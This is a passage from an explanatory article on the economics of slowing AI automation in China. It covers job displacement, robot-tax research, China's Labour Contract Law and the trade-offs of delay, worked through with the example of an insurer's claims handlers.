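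There is little sign that China is slowing automation in its factories. Companies worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Geopolitechs. The federation counted about 295,000 of them in China, more than half. In the first half of 2026, manufacturers had AI in over 34 percent of the uses the government considers most important, according to a Zhejiang Online headline. The figure of more than 30 percent for the end of 2025 is not directly comparable because it was a share of companies.

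These numbers show that adoption is high, but not how high it would have been if officials had worried less about jobs. Most of them also predate the guidelines. Scanlon's claim is therefore plausible for driverless vehicles but unproven for the rest of the economy. Scanlon also leaves open whether adoption will slow in the end.

### The economic case for going slower

Delay alone does not help much. Suppose the insurer's software costs 4 million yuan a year and the 120 handlers could eventually do equally valuable work elsewhere. If officials persuade the insurer to wait a year, the economy loses a year of the handlers' work in new jobs, worth 14.4 million yuan, but saves the 4 million yuan the software would have cost. The net cost is 10.4 million yuan, or about 87,000 per handler. If the handlers then spend just as long out of work, the delay has only postponed their unemployment. To cover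 its cost, the delay would have to shorten each handler's time without work by almost nine months.

Going slower makes more sense when many companies would otherwise cut jobs at once. If ten insurers in a city dismiss 120 people each in the same month, 1,200 claims handlers will compete for the same vacancies. If the insurers spread the cuts over three years, each group would have a better chance of finding work. Shen Wei, a language researcher at Central China Normal University, made this argument in China Youth Daily, adding that the new jobs may be in other places and require other skills.

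The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give a more formal argument in *Inefficient Automation*, which first appeared in 2022. They show that companies can automate too fast even if the government cares only about efficiency and not about inequality. Applied to the insurer, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A dismissed claims handler needs two years to move into another occupation. In the meantime, the handler's income falls from 10,000 yuan a month to perhaps 2,250.
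2. The handler would like to borrow against future wages, but banks rarely lend to unemployed people on the promise of a later job.
3. Money now is therefore worth much more to the handler than money later. The handler might gladly give up 130 yuan next year for 100 today. The insurer, which can borrow at 4 percent, would give up only 104.
4. Automation takes income from displaced workers early and raises output later. The insurer compares the two at its own 4 percent, so it gives the early losses too little weight and automates too soon.

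The direct remedy would be to lend or give the handler money. Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government cannot do this well enough, and find that it should slow automation while workers change occupations. In their 2022 calculations for the American economy, the best policy raised welfare by about 4 percent, and slowing automation remained worthwhile even with generous social insurance.

This argument fits China better than Germany, because only about a third of Chinese workers have unemployment insurance. It also implies that China would need to slow AI less if more workers were insured. But Beraja and Zorzi assume that displaced workers can move to jobs that machines do not reach. If AI soon takes over those jobs too, workers will have no jobs to move to, even with more time.

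### How much slower

Economists who have calculated the best tax on robots have found that it is small. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning consider a government that wants to reduce inequality but cannot design its income tax to compensate exactly the people who lose to robots. A robot tax then helps by supporting the wages of workers who compete with robots. Using American data, Costinot and Werning estimate the best rate at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also show that this rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

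*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In its model, young people can choose an occupation that robots do not threaten, but older workers in routine jobs can no longer switch. The best robot tax in this model is about 5 percent in the first decade, about 2 percent in the second and less than 1 percent in the third. It drops to zero once those workers have retired, because by then the tax would only make production less efficient.

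If the insurer paid these rates on software costing 4 million yuan a year, the tax would be between 40,000 and 200,000 yuan, or at most 1.4 percent of the wages the insurer would save. Such a tax might stop a company that expected to gain almost nothing from automating, but this insurer would still automate. The calculations are for robots, and AI may displace people faster, which could justify a higher rate. Even so, the calculations give little support to a hard limit such as a minimum share of human workers.

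Chinese supporters of a slower pace also make a political argument. In *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (China Education News, 2026), a Renmin University professor warns that unchecked replacement would cause more unemployment than society can bear, and that the resulting resistance would hold back AI. The Wuhan dispute lends this some support. A government that expects protests to stop a technology could rationally accept a slower rollout, but officials could also use the argument to favour groups that can protest over groups that cannot.

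### What slowing down costs

The cost of slowing automation depends partly on foreign competition. Chinese insurers mostly compete with one another, so officials could slow automation at all of them without China losing much business to other countries. A clothing exporter competes with factories in Vietnam and Bangladesh, where wages are lower. If it is not allowed to automate, it may lose its orders, and its workers would then lose their jobs anyway. The industries in which the State Council urges caution include some of the most exposed to this risk.

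Sheehan thinks China has more room than most countries to slow the replacement of workers, because it dominates many supply chains and customers cannot easily go elsewhere. This may be more true of electronics, where suppliers cluster close together, than of simple garments.

Slowing the replacement of workers can also harm people who are looking for work. A company that has to keep staff it no longer needs can stop recruiting. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told Beijing News that companies may adjust to AI by freezing recruitment. The government pays employers up to 1,500 yuan for each recent graduate or unemployed young person they hire, but that will seldom change whether a company fills a job that pays 120,000 yuan a year.

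Strict dismissal rules may even encourage automation, because companies don't have to pay severance when they stop using software. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found that when American state courts made it harder to dismiss workers, companies hired and dismissed fewer people, used more capital per worker and became less productive. But employment also grew strongly, which the theory does not predict, and they called their findings tentative. Giorgio Presidente found in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023) that companies invest more in robots in countries whose institutions favour workers. These countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence that dismissal rules cause automation.

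China's Labour Contract Law, which took effect in January 2008, changed what employers did despite the doubts about enforcement. Xiaoying Li and Richard Freeman surveyed migrant workers in the Pearl River Delta, a manufacturing region in the south, and found that because of the law, more of them had written contracts and social insurance and fewer had unpaid wages.

Employers also looked for ways around the law. Shortly before it took effect, the technology company Huawei had about 7,000 long-serving employees resign and reapply for their jobs. Many saw this as an attempt to avoid giving them open-ended contracts. Companies also turned to agency workers, and the official union federation estimated that there were about 60 million of them by 2011. Lawmakers restricted agency work the following year.

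The law may also have pushed companies towards new technology. Ni Xiaoran and Zhu Yujie (2016) compared listed Chinese companies and found that those relying most on labour innovated more after 2008. This could raise productivity, but it would undermine a government's attempt to slow automation through dismissal rules. The global financial crisis hit Chinese exporters in the same year, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of the crisis and the law.

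This side effect is more worrying because, in the early American data on AI, young people's employment has fallen mainly through weaker hiring. Officials who persuade the insurer to keep its 120 handlers for two more years should therefore also check how many trainees it takes on in that time.
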